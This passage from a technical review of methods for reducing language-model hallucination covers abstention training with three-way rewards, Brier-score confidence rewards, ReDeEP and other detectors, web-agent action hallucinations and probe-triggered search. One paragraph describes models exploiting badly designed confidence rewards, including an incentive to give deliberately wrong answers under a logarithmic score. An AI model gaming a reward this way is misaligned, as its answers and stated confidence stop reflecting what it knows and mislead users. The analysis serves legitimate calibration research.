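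Part of the reason is probably that every relabelled question has the same target reply, so a model can fit those examples better just by making "I don't know" more likely for all questions. The labels also describe the model as it was before training, and fine-tuning can change which questions it gets right. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to improve the labels by basing them on the model's internal states. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned this way often fails to carry over to other subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

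### Three scores instead of two

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the confidence-target rule with $t = 0.5$. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores above average when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and below average when the reverse is true. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain on some questions and answer others, without anyone labelling them in advance.

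With a two-way reward, an abstention and a wrong answer both score −1, so training has no reason to prefer the abstention.

Wei and colleagues trained two chat models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over the four sets, as shares of all questions, for models answering without search results. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how many wrong answers each model would have given before this training if it had abstained as often as the trained model, but at random.

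| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | – |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 15.4% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | – |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | – |
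| Fine-tuned on answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | – |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 33.3% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | – |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 32.1% |

The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention and increased false answers in both models, as expected from the argument about incentives. The three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%. Accuracy fell by only about one point for Llama and by four points for Qwen. If the models had abstained at random, another 10 to 12 percentage points of their responses would have been wrong instead of right.

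R-Tuning on Llama removed almost exactly as many wrong answers as declining questions at random would have. Fine-tuning on answers alone lowered Llama's accuracy by seven points, so R-Tuning may have taught the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong while also making its answers worse. Either way, the user sees no benefit over random refusal.

Wei and colleagues also changed the score for abstaining, which changes how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining. They used Llama on CRAG, with search results in the prompt. Without further training, Llama answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly.

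| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first setting to the second reduces wrong answers by more than seven points and right answers by about one. The next step reduces wrong answers by less than four points and right answers by six. That further step is still worthwhile for someone who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, but not for someone who weighs them equally.

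The method also held up on GSM8K, where R-Tuning had failed badly. Llama got 84.6% right, 12.7% wrong and abstained on the remaining 2.7%.

Three-way rewards don't always work this well. *KARL* (2026) warns that a model may start abstaining on everything early in training. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score and learning stops. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Granite-3.3-2B ended up abstaining on everything in medical multiple-choice questions when an abstention earned 0.3. With the same reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of the questions and got 10.3% wrong, which leaves about 49% right. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed because the model hardly ever said "I don't know", so there were almost no abstentions to reward.

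Newer methods adjust the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use search, estimates the model's chance $p$ of answering each question correctly. It rewards an abstention with $1-p$, minus a correction when the model abstains too often, so abstaining on an easy question earns little.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstaining the same reward as a right answer. On its own, this reward would favour a model that never answers, but training also discourages large changes in behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

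### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier score is

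$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last part by stating a different confidence, and the first part is zero only when $q = p$. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states 70%, and 0.29 if it states 99%. Squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $y$, the same model would do best by claiming 100%.

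An honest model's expected reward is $p^2$, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence would remove this incentive. If the reward used the logarithmic score instead, a model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would receive about −0.31 on average for giving that answer with 30% confidence, but 0 for deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards of this general kind, and that they lose accuracy mainly on harder questions.

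Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the evidence was often too incomplete to justify a confident answer. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards only right answers. The three middle rows show results for the model trained with ordinary RL when its confidence comes from another source.

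| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary RL, second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary RL, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
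| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLCR-trained model's stated confidence was far better calibrated, and it best separated right from wrong answers on unfamiliar question sets. On HotpotQA itself, token probability separated them slightly better. The linear probe did poorly, but this wasn't a fair test of what probes can do, because the probe read only the final layer and probes in other studies often worked better on middle layers.

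RLCR doesn't reduce false answers by itself. On HotpotQA, 37.9% of answers were wrong after RLCR, compared with 37.0% after ordinary RL. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score in fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to follow any confidence target. They first did what Kalai and colleagues propose, putting a random target in each prompt and scoring the answer by the rule for that target. But Qwen3-4B abstained about as often whatever the target was, and it abstained too much even when the target was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

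They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and applied the target afterwards, withholding the answer if $q$ was below $t$. To get a single reward, they rescaled the rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, and averaged it over all targets from 0 to 1. A right answer gets

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

and a wrong one gets $-q^2$. These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. Training for honest confidence with the Brier score is therefore the same as training for every confidence target at once, with equal weight on each.

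Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on SimpleQA and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They plot error rates at each target without listing the numbers, but they do report the share of questions handled correctly at a target of 0.5, counting both right answers given and wrong answers withheld. From that share and the accuracy, a reader can calculate limits on the share of all questions that got a false answer.

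| Test and model | Wrong at target 0 | Wrong at target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, Qwen3-4B with ordinary RL | 63.9% | 25.1% to 61.2% |
| BeyondAIME, Qwen3-4B with Brier reward | 60.5% | at most 21.8% |
| BeyondAIME, GPT-5 | 32.0% | at most 28.2% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B untrained | 93.8% | 79.6% to 85.8% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B with Brier reward | 94.2% | 40.2% to 46.0% |

At a target of 1, the trained model gave no false answers on BeyondAIME, but a model that always abstains would also give none.

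On BeyondAIME, the trained model gave fewer false answers without becoming less accurate. Its accuracy was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% from ordinary RL. Its confidence also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary RL and 0.71 for GPT-5.

Wu and colleagues say that their small model judges its own uncertainty better than frontier models do. This holds on some measures, including AUROC on BeyondAIME, but a user would still be better off with GPT-5. Averaged over all targets, their figures imply about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one from the trained model and about 2.6 from GPT-5. They prefer to measure improvement over answering every question, which gives a model that starts out wrong most of the time more room to improve.

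Training on mathematics cut false answers to SimpleQA's factual questions by about half, so some of the skill transfers. But the model could answer only about 6% of the questions correctly, and it was still confident enough to give false answers to at least 40% of them. GPT-5 was more accurate and much better calibrated.

Wu and colleagues trained their model with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict how well an answer will score. They also tested the critic's predictions as a measure of confidence. The critic starts as a copy of the model, so it resembles a probe, except that the whole network behind it can be trained. On BeyondAIME, it was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence and nearly as good at separating right from wrong answers (0.88 for the critic, 0.90 for stated confidence). Using the critic this way requires almost no extra computation,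 because PPO trains it anyway.

### Whether this training changes the refusal pathway

Abstention training may work by strengthening the pathway that interpretability researchers have described. It could connect the signal for an unfamiliar name more strongly to refusal, which should make a model more selective. Or it could make refusal more likely for every question, which should make refusals look random. The three-way reward's results look more like the first case, and R-Tuning's results on Llama look more like the second. But we can't tell from behaviour alone, because fine-tuning also changed how well Llama answered.

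A direct test would compare the same model's internals before and after abstention training. Researchers could measure whether the familiarity signal had changed, then check whether a natural change in it affected refusal more than before. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. The comparison of base and chat versions of Gemma comes close, but it covers all of post-training, not just abstention training. CASAL is designed to strengthen refusal inside the model, and ordinary abstention training may work differently.

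In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied abstention in models that were already trained. They compared prompts that differed in one phrase, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. From 64 such pairs, they computed a direction for missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. They also computed one for ambiguous questions and one for harmful requests. Adding or subtracting each direction in the middle layers changed how often the model abstained, but random directions had no effect.

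The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests overlap a little, with a cosine similarity of 0.19. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Steering against the harm direction also affected the model's answers to questions about missing knowledge. In one example, the model had doubted that a film had a character called Susie Trenton, but after steering it named an actress who had supposedly played her.

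*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of refusal directions looked only at safety. If knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share mechanisms, abstention training might make a model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, and training against such refusals might bring back some hallucinations. Developers could check for both effects fairly easily by running safety and factual tests before and after either kind of training.

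## Retrieval and search, and the errors that remain

A search engine can supply facts that the model never learned, while abstention training can at best turn a false answer into "I don't know". In one test of a small open model, searching raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but the model still failed most of the questions.

A model with search can fail because the search misses the answer, or because the model contradicts a passage that contains it. Interpretability researchers have a plausible explanation for these contradictions, but the best-known detector based on it gets much of its apparent success from recognising the type of task. It is also unclear whether using a probe to decide when to search works better than always searching.

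### From recalling a fact to reading it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software turns the user's question into a search query and looks for matching passages on the web or in a collection of documents. It adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. In newer systems, the model writes the queries itself and can search several times. As *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) observes, the model then no longer has to store all the information, only to find and use it.

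Suppose the passages contain the answer with probability $r$. The model answers correctly with probability $c$ if they do and $m$ if they don't. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = rc + (1-r)m$$

Suppose the search finds a passage containing the answer for 80% of questions ($r = 0.8$), and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has that passage ($c = 0.9$) and 30% of the time when it doesn't ($m = 0.3$). Accuracy is then 78%. If the model never abstains, 14 of the 22 percentage points of error come from missing passages and 8 from failing to use good ones. A better search engine raises $r$, while research on the model's internals mostly concerns $c$.

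A retrieved passage can also be wrong. A model that copies an outdated claim from a web page gives a false answer, and a detector that checks only whether the answer agrees with the page will miss the error. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that the benefit of retrieval depends critically on the quality of the search and the relevance of the documents.

### Accuracy with and without search

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a search tool and varied the instructions. The table compares the model's accuracy when it was told not to use tools with its accuracy under a neutral prompt. Accuracy is the share of all questions where the reply contained the reference answer. Each set has 250 questions, except Bamboogle, which has 63.

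| Question set | Accuracy, told not to search | Searches per question | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.6% | 0.7 | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA | 53.2% | 0.5 | 69.6% | 1.4 |
| HotpotQA | 19.2% | 0.7 | 26.0% | 3.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.8% | 0.6 | 36.4% | 2.7 |
| Bamboogle | 23.8% | 0.9 | 25.4% | 3.0 |
| MuSiQue | 8.8% | 0.6 | 19.6% | 3.3 |

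The model often searched even when instructed not to, so the table probably understates the benefit of search. In another setting, the model made only 33 searches over the 250 TriviaQA questions and got 46.4% right, 23 points below its score with the neutral prompt. These figures aren't hallucination rates because the scoring doesn't separate false answers from abstentions.

Finding the right text doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Mistral-7B on balance corrected little more than half of its confident errors, even when the prompt contained the answer.

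### Copying heads and remembered content

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied why models contradict an accurate, relevant passage they have been given. They focused on copying heads and feed-forward layers. Copying heads are attention heads that tend to carry the tokens they attend to into the output. Feed-forward layers are the blocks of neurons within each layer of the model, which earlier research links to stored facts. They propose that a model hallucinates when information from the passage gets lost and the later feed-forward layers add too much remembered content.

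For each generated token $t$ and copying head $k$, the researchers took the 10% of passage tokens that received the most attention. They averaged those tokens' final hidden states to get $e_{t,k}$ and compared the result with the generated token's own final hidden state $h_t$:

$$E_{t,k} = \frac{e_{t,k} \cdot h_t}{\lVert e_{t,k} \rVert\, \lVert h_t \rVert}$$

A high $E$ suggests that the output uses what the head attended to. To measure remembered content, they applied the logit lens before and after feed-forward layer $l$ and calculated how far the two sets of token probabilities differed, which gives $P_{t,l}$. The hallucination score for a token is

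$$H_t = \alpha \sum_{l} P_{t,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{k} E_{t,k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights tuned on labelled data.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average $E$ on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones, and $P$ in the later layers was higher on hallucinated answers. When the model hallucinated, the part of the document it attended to most was the relevant one 77.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. So the model usually attends to the right text but loses the information afterwards.

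To test for causation, the researchers added noise to the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, made five feed-forward layers ten times stronger. Each edit lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same edit to nearby components did. This shows that the components matter for truthful answers, but strong edits like these are weaker evidence about natural hallucinations.

### What the ReDeEP score detects

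RAGTruth is a set of answers that people checked against supplied documents. On this set, the better of two versions of the detector ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B, the highest for each model among the detectors compared.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced most of this to differences between the tasks in RAGTruth, which mixes answering questions, summarising news, and writing text from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the data task, compared with 52% on questions and 46% on summaries. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the data task, whose prompts are full of brackets and field names. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The last row shows a rule that flags every response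 to the data task and no others, so it does no better than guessing within any one task.

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Summaries | Writing from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, token version | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Flag the data task | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ReDeEP barely beats the rule overall and does worse than guessing on the data task. In Llama-2-13B, it scored 0.82 overall but only 0.53 to 0.67 within tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, its AUROC was 0.52.

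The researchers report that linear probes transferred just as badly, but this is less certain. The probes' AUROCs mostly equal their precision or recall to four decimal places, which suggests that they calculated the AUROCs from yes-or-no predictions. If so, badly placed thresholds may explain some of the drop.

Sun, Zang and colleagues also tried to prevent hallucinations. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, their method multiplied the output of the copying heads by 5 and that of the chosen feed-forward layers by 0.2 (or by 2 and 0.5 on their other dataset). GPT-4o then judged whether the resulting answers or ordinary ones were more truthful. The researchers conclude that the method reduces hallucination "to a certain extent". These comparisons don't measure the hallucination rate, and an answer judged more truthful can still contain false claims.

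### Later detectors

Newer detectors have improved on ReDeEP's headline scores. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) recorded each SAE feature's highest activity over an answer, kept the features most informative about hallucination, and fitted a simple additive model to them. This raised the AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.75 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.82 to 0.90 in Llama-2-13B. These scores pool the three tasks, so some of the gain may again come from recognising which task an answer belongs to. Dubanowska and colleagues found no consistent benefit from SAE features.

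Other designs, like *Grounding Probes*, use one model to read another's answers, so they also work with commercial systems. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 on RAGTruth with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. A Llama reader with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 8 billion. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on signals from Qwen3-0.6B and applied them to answers from GPT-4.1-mini. They also traced these errors to remembered content from later feed-forward layers.

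*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) addresses ReDeEP's need for extensive tuning. It measures the use of remembered knowledge by tracking how the predicted tokens change from layer to layer, and reports AUROC gains of up to 13 points over earlier methods of this type. Long documents remain a practical problem for ReDeEP because it stores every attention weight, and that storage grows with the square of the text's length (*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

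Semantic entropy seems poorly suited to these errors. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six open models on questions answered from memory and on questions about supplied passages, including passages that contradicted real-world facts or themselves. Methods that sample several answers, including semantic entropy, worked on errors from memory but generally failed on errors about the passage, probably because the model often repeats the same misreading. Measuring the model's attention to the input as it generated each token worked better.

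Models can also get citations wrong. If a model cites a document that the search never returned, ordinary software can catch the error by checking the list of results. A citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim is much harder to catch. *FACTUM* (2026) argues that ReDeEP is too imprecise for citations, partly because the logit lens is unreliable and partly because the context score covers the whole prompt, including instructions. But ReDeEP's published formula uses only the retrieved text, so the second criticism may not apply to every version.

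### Web page elements that don't exist

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, for example by clicking on a page, reading the result and choosing its next step. It can hallucinate even when the relevant source is in its prompt. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B carry out tasks on live websites. The prompt listed the available actions at each step, and the researchers counted any other action as hallucinated. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, for instance, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

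A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction as the model began to name the element corrected up to 85% of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions in the same proportions, that would reduce hallucinated actions from 326 to about 96. This is one of the larger effects of steering on any kind of hallucination, although an action counts as corrected if it is on the list, even if it isn't useful for the task.

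Both the probe and the steering worked much less well when the researchers changed the action list from a structured data format to a numbered list, so the direction seems to depend partly on how the prompt presents the actions. A simpler remedy is to have software reject any action that isn't on the list.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried *ReDeEP*'s remedy of strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers. The best of many combinations corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones, a net improvement of about 13 per 1,000 actions. Making one feed-forward layer ten times stronger produced invalid actions, but these were garbled strings, unlike the plausible search boxes that the model invents on its own. This is a good reason to doubt that such edits reproduce what normally causes hallucinations.

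The researchers could partly explain these hallucinations. Logit lens results suggested that the model often settles on a plan, such as searching, and then names an element that fits it. Corrupting and restoring parts of the prompt showed that the action list influences the choice. But the researchers couldn't identify which property of the list leads to a hallucination, or find a small group of components responsible for it. Removing the action the model had correctly chosen led to a hallucination only 38% of the time. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its history, so even the relevant part of the prompt varied. SAE features learned from ordinary text didn't help, because the ones that best separated valid from hallucinated actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

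### Deciding when to search

Searching for every question takes time and costs money, so many systems search only when they detect a need. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes systems that search when a generated token has low probability, read the model's internal states, or train the model to request a search. *Structured but Silent* (2026) names MeCo and Chain-of-Tools as examples of systems that use hidden states to decide whether to call a tool.

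Sun, Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They built a benchmark of 18 simulated environments, covering arithmetic, factual lookup and tracing procedures such as computer code. They labelled a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed without tools. A linear probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted these labels with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. Their system uses the probe's prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it needs a tool or that it can answer directly, and the model continues from there.

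The next table compares triggers on Qwen3-4B at similar numbers of tool calls. With no trigger, the model scored 89.2% and made 0.94 calls per task.

| Trigger | Accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task | Accuracy at about 0.6 calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| Asking the model if it can answer without tools | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Probability that the reply starts with a tool call | 85.6% | 82.9% |

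The probe does better by three to six points and adds less than a millisecond per task. The method in the last row differs slightly from the trigger that the survey describes, because it uses the model's tendency to call a tool rather than its confidence in an answer. The benefit varies between models. Across all six models, the probe cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but accuracy fell by ten points for Llama-3.1-8B.

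The benchmark is also easier for a probe than real questions are. Its hard tasks include invented entities and arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, so a probe can largely identify them from their wording. On the six question sets from the first table, probes trained on each set had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.84. The totals below, calculated from the paper's results, cover all 1,313 questions.

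| Qwen3-4B with search | Right answers | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Told not to search | 379 (28.9%) | 847 |
| Neutral prompt | 507 (38.6%) | 3,096 |
| Told that using the tool is mandatory | 509 (38.8%) | 1,660 |
| Probe, best threshold for each set | 521 (39.7%) | 1,742 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues emphasise that the probe reduces searches by up to 56% compared with the neutral prompt. But telling the model it must use the tool reduces searches slightly more overall, apparently because the model then stops after about one search per question. The probe got 12 more questions right than this instruction and used 82 more searches. The comparison also favours the probe, because the researchers chose its threshold for each question set after seeing the test results. On Natural Questions, the probe was nearly three points less accurate than always searching.

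A trigger can save many searches only if the model can answer many questions without them. A third of the benchmark's tasks are easy by design, but Qwen3-4B got only 29% of the search questions right when told not to search, even though it still searched sometimes. A trigger should save more searches with a larger model. But *Fast or Better?* (2025) notes that a trigger of this kind is impractical for users of closed commercial models.

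## Comparing the methods at equal abstention and equal cost

The comparison of search triggers on Qwen3-4B held the number of tool calls roughly constant, so the probe couldn't do better just by triggering more searches. Few studies of hallucination are this strict. A method that makes a model abstain more often will usually remove more false answers, and a detector trained on millions of web-checked claims should beat one trained on none, but neither result shows that looking inside the model helped.

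In fair comparisons, output confidence often does about as well as a probe and sometimes better, though there is some evidence that the two work best together. Researchers have tested almost none of the main methods built on model internals against an alternative with the same labels, abstention rate and compute. The cap on preference training comes closest to such a test, but it left the share of wrong answers unchanged.

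### What has to be equal

To credit interpretability with a reduction in hallucination, researchers need to keep several things the same on both sides:

- The model, including its post-training. Huang and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.80 for probes on one version of Mistral-7B and 0.69 for the entropy of the final output on another version. The probes look better, but the difference could come from the models.
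- The labels. If a probe learns from 25,000 checked answers, its rival should be able to learn from them too.
- The share of questions the model declines.
- The compute, including whatever it took to produce the labels.

The baseline must also be strong, either ordinary fine-tuning or a detector that uses only the model's outputs. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a good example of such a detector, a logistic classifier fitted to the average, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of an answer's token log-probabilities. The classifier gets the same training as a probe but uses no hidden states, and it adds two milliseconds.

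### Declining 264 questions

Model A, from the 1,000-question example, gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong. Suppose a probe flags its wrong answers with a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.85, the figures Prasad and colleagues report for their monitor on claims in long answers. The probe flags 224 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and Model A abstains on all 264.

The error rate among attempted questions falls from 40% to 24%. To find out how much of this drop is due to the hidden states, we need to compare it with the drop if Model A instead declined the 264 answers to which it gave the lowest probability. In the table, we assume that 190 of those would be wrong.

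| Which 264 questions Model A declines | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 442 | 294 | 40% |
| Lowest confidence (assumed) | 526 | 210 | 29% |
| Flagged by the probe | 560 | 176 | 24% |
| Chosen by a perfect detector | 600 | 136 | 18% |

In this example, the probe removes 224 wrong answers, but only 34 more than the confidence threshold does. Comparing the probe only with normal answering would therefore overstate what it adds. At equal abstention, a method that withholds more wrong answers also keeps that many more right answers.

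The result could still depend on the choice of 264. A stricter threshold might favour the probe and a looser one might favour confidence, so researchers should try every threshold $\tau$. If $n_\tau$ of $N$ questions remain after abstention and $w_\tau$ of the answers to them are wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_\tau}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{w_\tau}{n_\tau}$$

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If the probe's curve is below the confidence curve everywhere, the probe is better for every user. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many declined questions the user can accept. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. For Model A, abstaining at random gives an area of 0.40 and a perfect detector gives 0.09.

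Long answers need a different unit of coverage, because a model can abstain partway through. *LEMON* (2026) stops the text the first time confidence drops below the threshold and measures coverage in tokens, though counting claims would also work. If a model goes from 60 claims with 12 false to 30 claims with 6 false, it makes half as many false claims but is no more reliable, because 20% of its claims are still false.

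### Output confidence as a rival

Evidence from direct comparisons is mixed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence beat a probe on hidden states in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. The gap in AUROC was 0.09 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.16 for Pythia-6.9B. The comparison used the probe's best layer and position, which makes the result more convincing. But the probe was tested only at the first few positions, while the confidence score could apparently use the whole answer.

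*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83 from 33 measurements taken without hidden states, and 0.75 to 0.79 after adding hidden states from four layers. It concludes that hidden states don't reliably encode hallucination. That is too strong, because an ideal classifier would ignore useless inputs rather than get worse. The classifier probably overfitted to the 16,384 extra numbers per token.

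The best evidence for probes comes from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which combined entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness. The combination gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than entropy alone on three question sets and four model families. On biomedical questions, entropy alone could get Ministral 8B's error rate very low only by declining nearly every question, because some of the model's wrong answers had very low entropy. However, the probe had the advantage of training on labels, while entropy ranks answers without them. A classifier like the one in *PARALLAX* might have achieved part of the same improvement.

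"Output confidence" also covers several different scores, and any probe can look good when compared with a weak one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested three scores on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with Qwen-7B answering 80% of them. The error rate was 44.4% using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, 39.5% when the model checked its own answer, and 37.5% using the summed log-probability. A probe with a 40% error rate would therefore do better than average log-probability but worse than the other two. The best score also depends on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error rate was 36.9% with average log-probability and 27.1% with self-checking.

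Confidence thresholds have their own limits. Huang and colleagues tried them on answers to which the model gave at least 95% probability. In Mistral-7B, 74.6% of these answers were right, and declining the least confident fifth raised that to 77.7%. Per 1,000 such answers, the threshold removes about 76 wrong ones, compared with 51 for random abstention. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. (The areas the paper gives for these curves seem to describe a different sample. Random abstention should have an area equal to the error rate, about 0.25 for Mistral, but the paper gives 0.51.)

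A confidence threshold compares well with DoLa, which uses an intermediate layer. Huang and colleagues tuned an entropy threshold to keep at least 97% of confident right answers, and it removed more confident errors than DoLa in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the threshold removed 7.4% of confident errors and DoLa removed 3.4%, while both lost almost the same share of right answers. DoLa's best result, removing 8.3% in Llama-3-8B, comes from a separate test in which it beat the threshold.

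### Labels from a search engine

Obeso et al. and Prasad et al. trained their probes on the results of a very large number of web searches. A probe can't look up a new fact, but it can learn which kinds of detail searches tend not to confirm, such as page numbers in legal citations. Semantic entropy doesn't use this information, so some of the probes' advantage over it may come from the searches used in training.

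Gemini used those searches to check about 77,000 answers twice each, to label claims for the monitor. It could instead have checked about 154,000 new answers once. Direct checking would also catch far more false claims than the monitor, which caught 56%, since Prasad and colleagues measured recall against Gemini's own verdicts. A company that expects to serve fewer than about 154,000 answers would do better to check them directly, if its users can wait. For a chatbot with millions of users, the monitor soon becomes much cheaper.

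Using the same grader for training and testing is a further problem. Suppose 30 of the 224 "wrong" answers that the probe caught in Model A were actually right, but too obscure for the grader to confirm. The probe would really have withheld 194 wrong answers and 70 right ones. If the same grader made the same mistakes in the final test, it would still count 224 wrong and 40 right. A confidence threshold hasn't been trained to match those mistakes, so the error favours the probe. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing their prompts and tools makes most labels consistent "by construction".

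### From small models to current ones

Most of these experiments use open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which get many factual questions wrong. Detectors look better in this setting because there are more errors to find.

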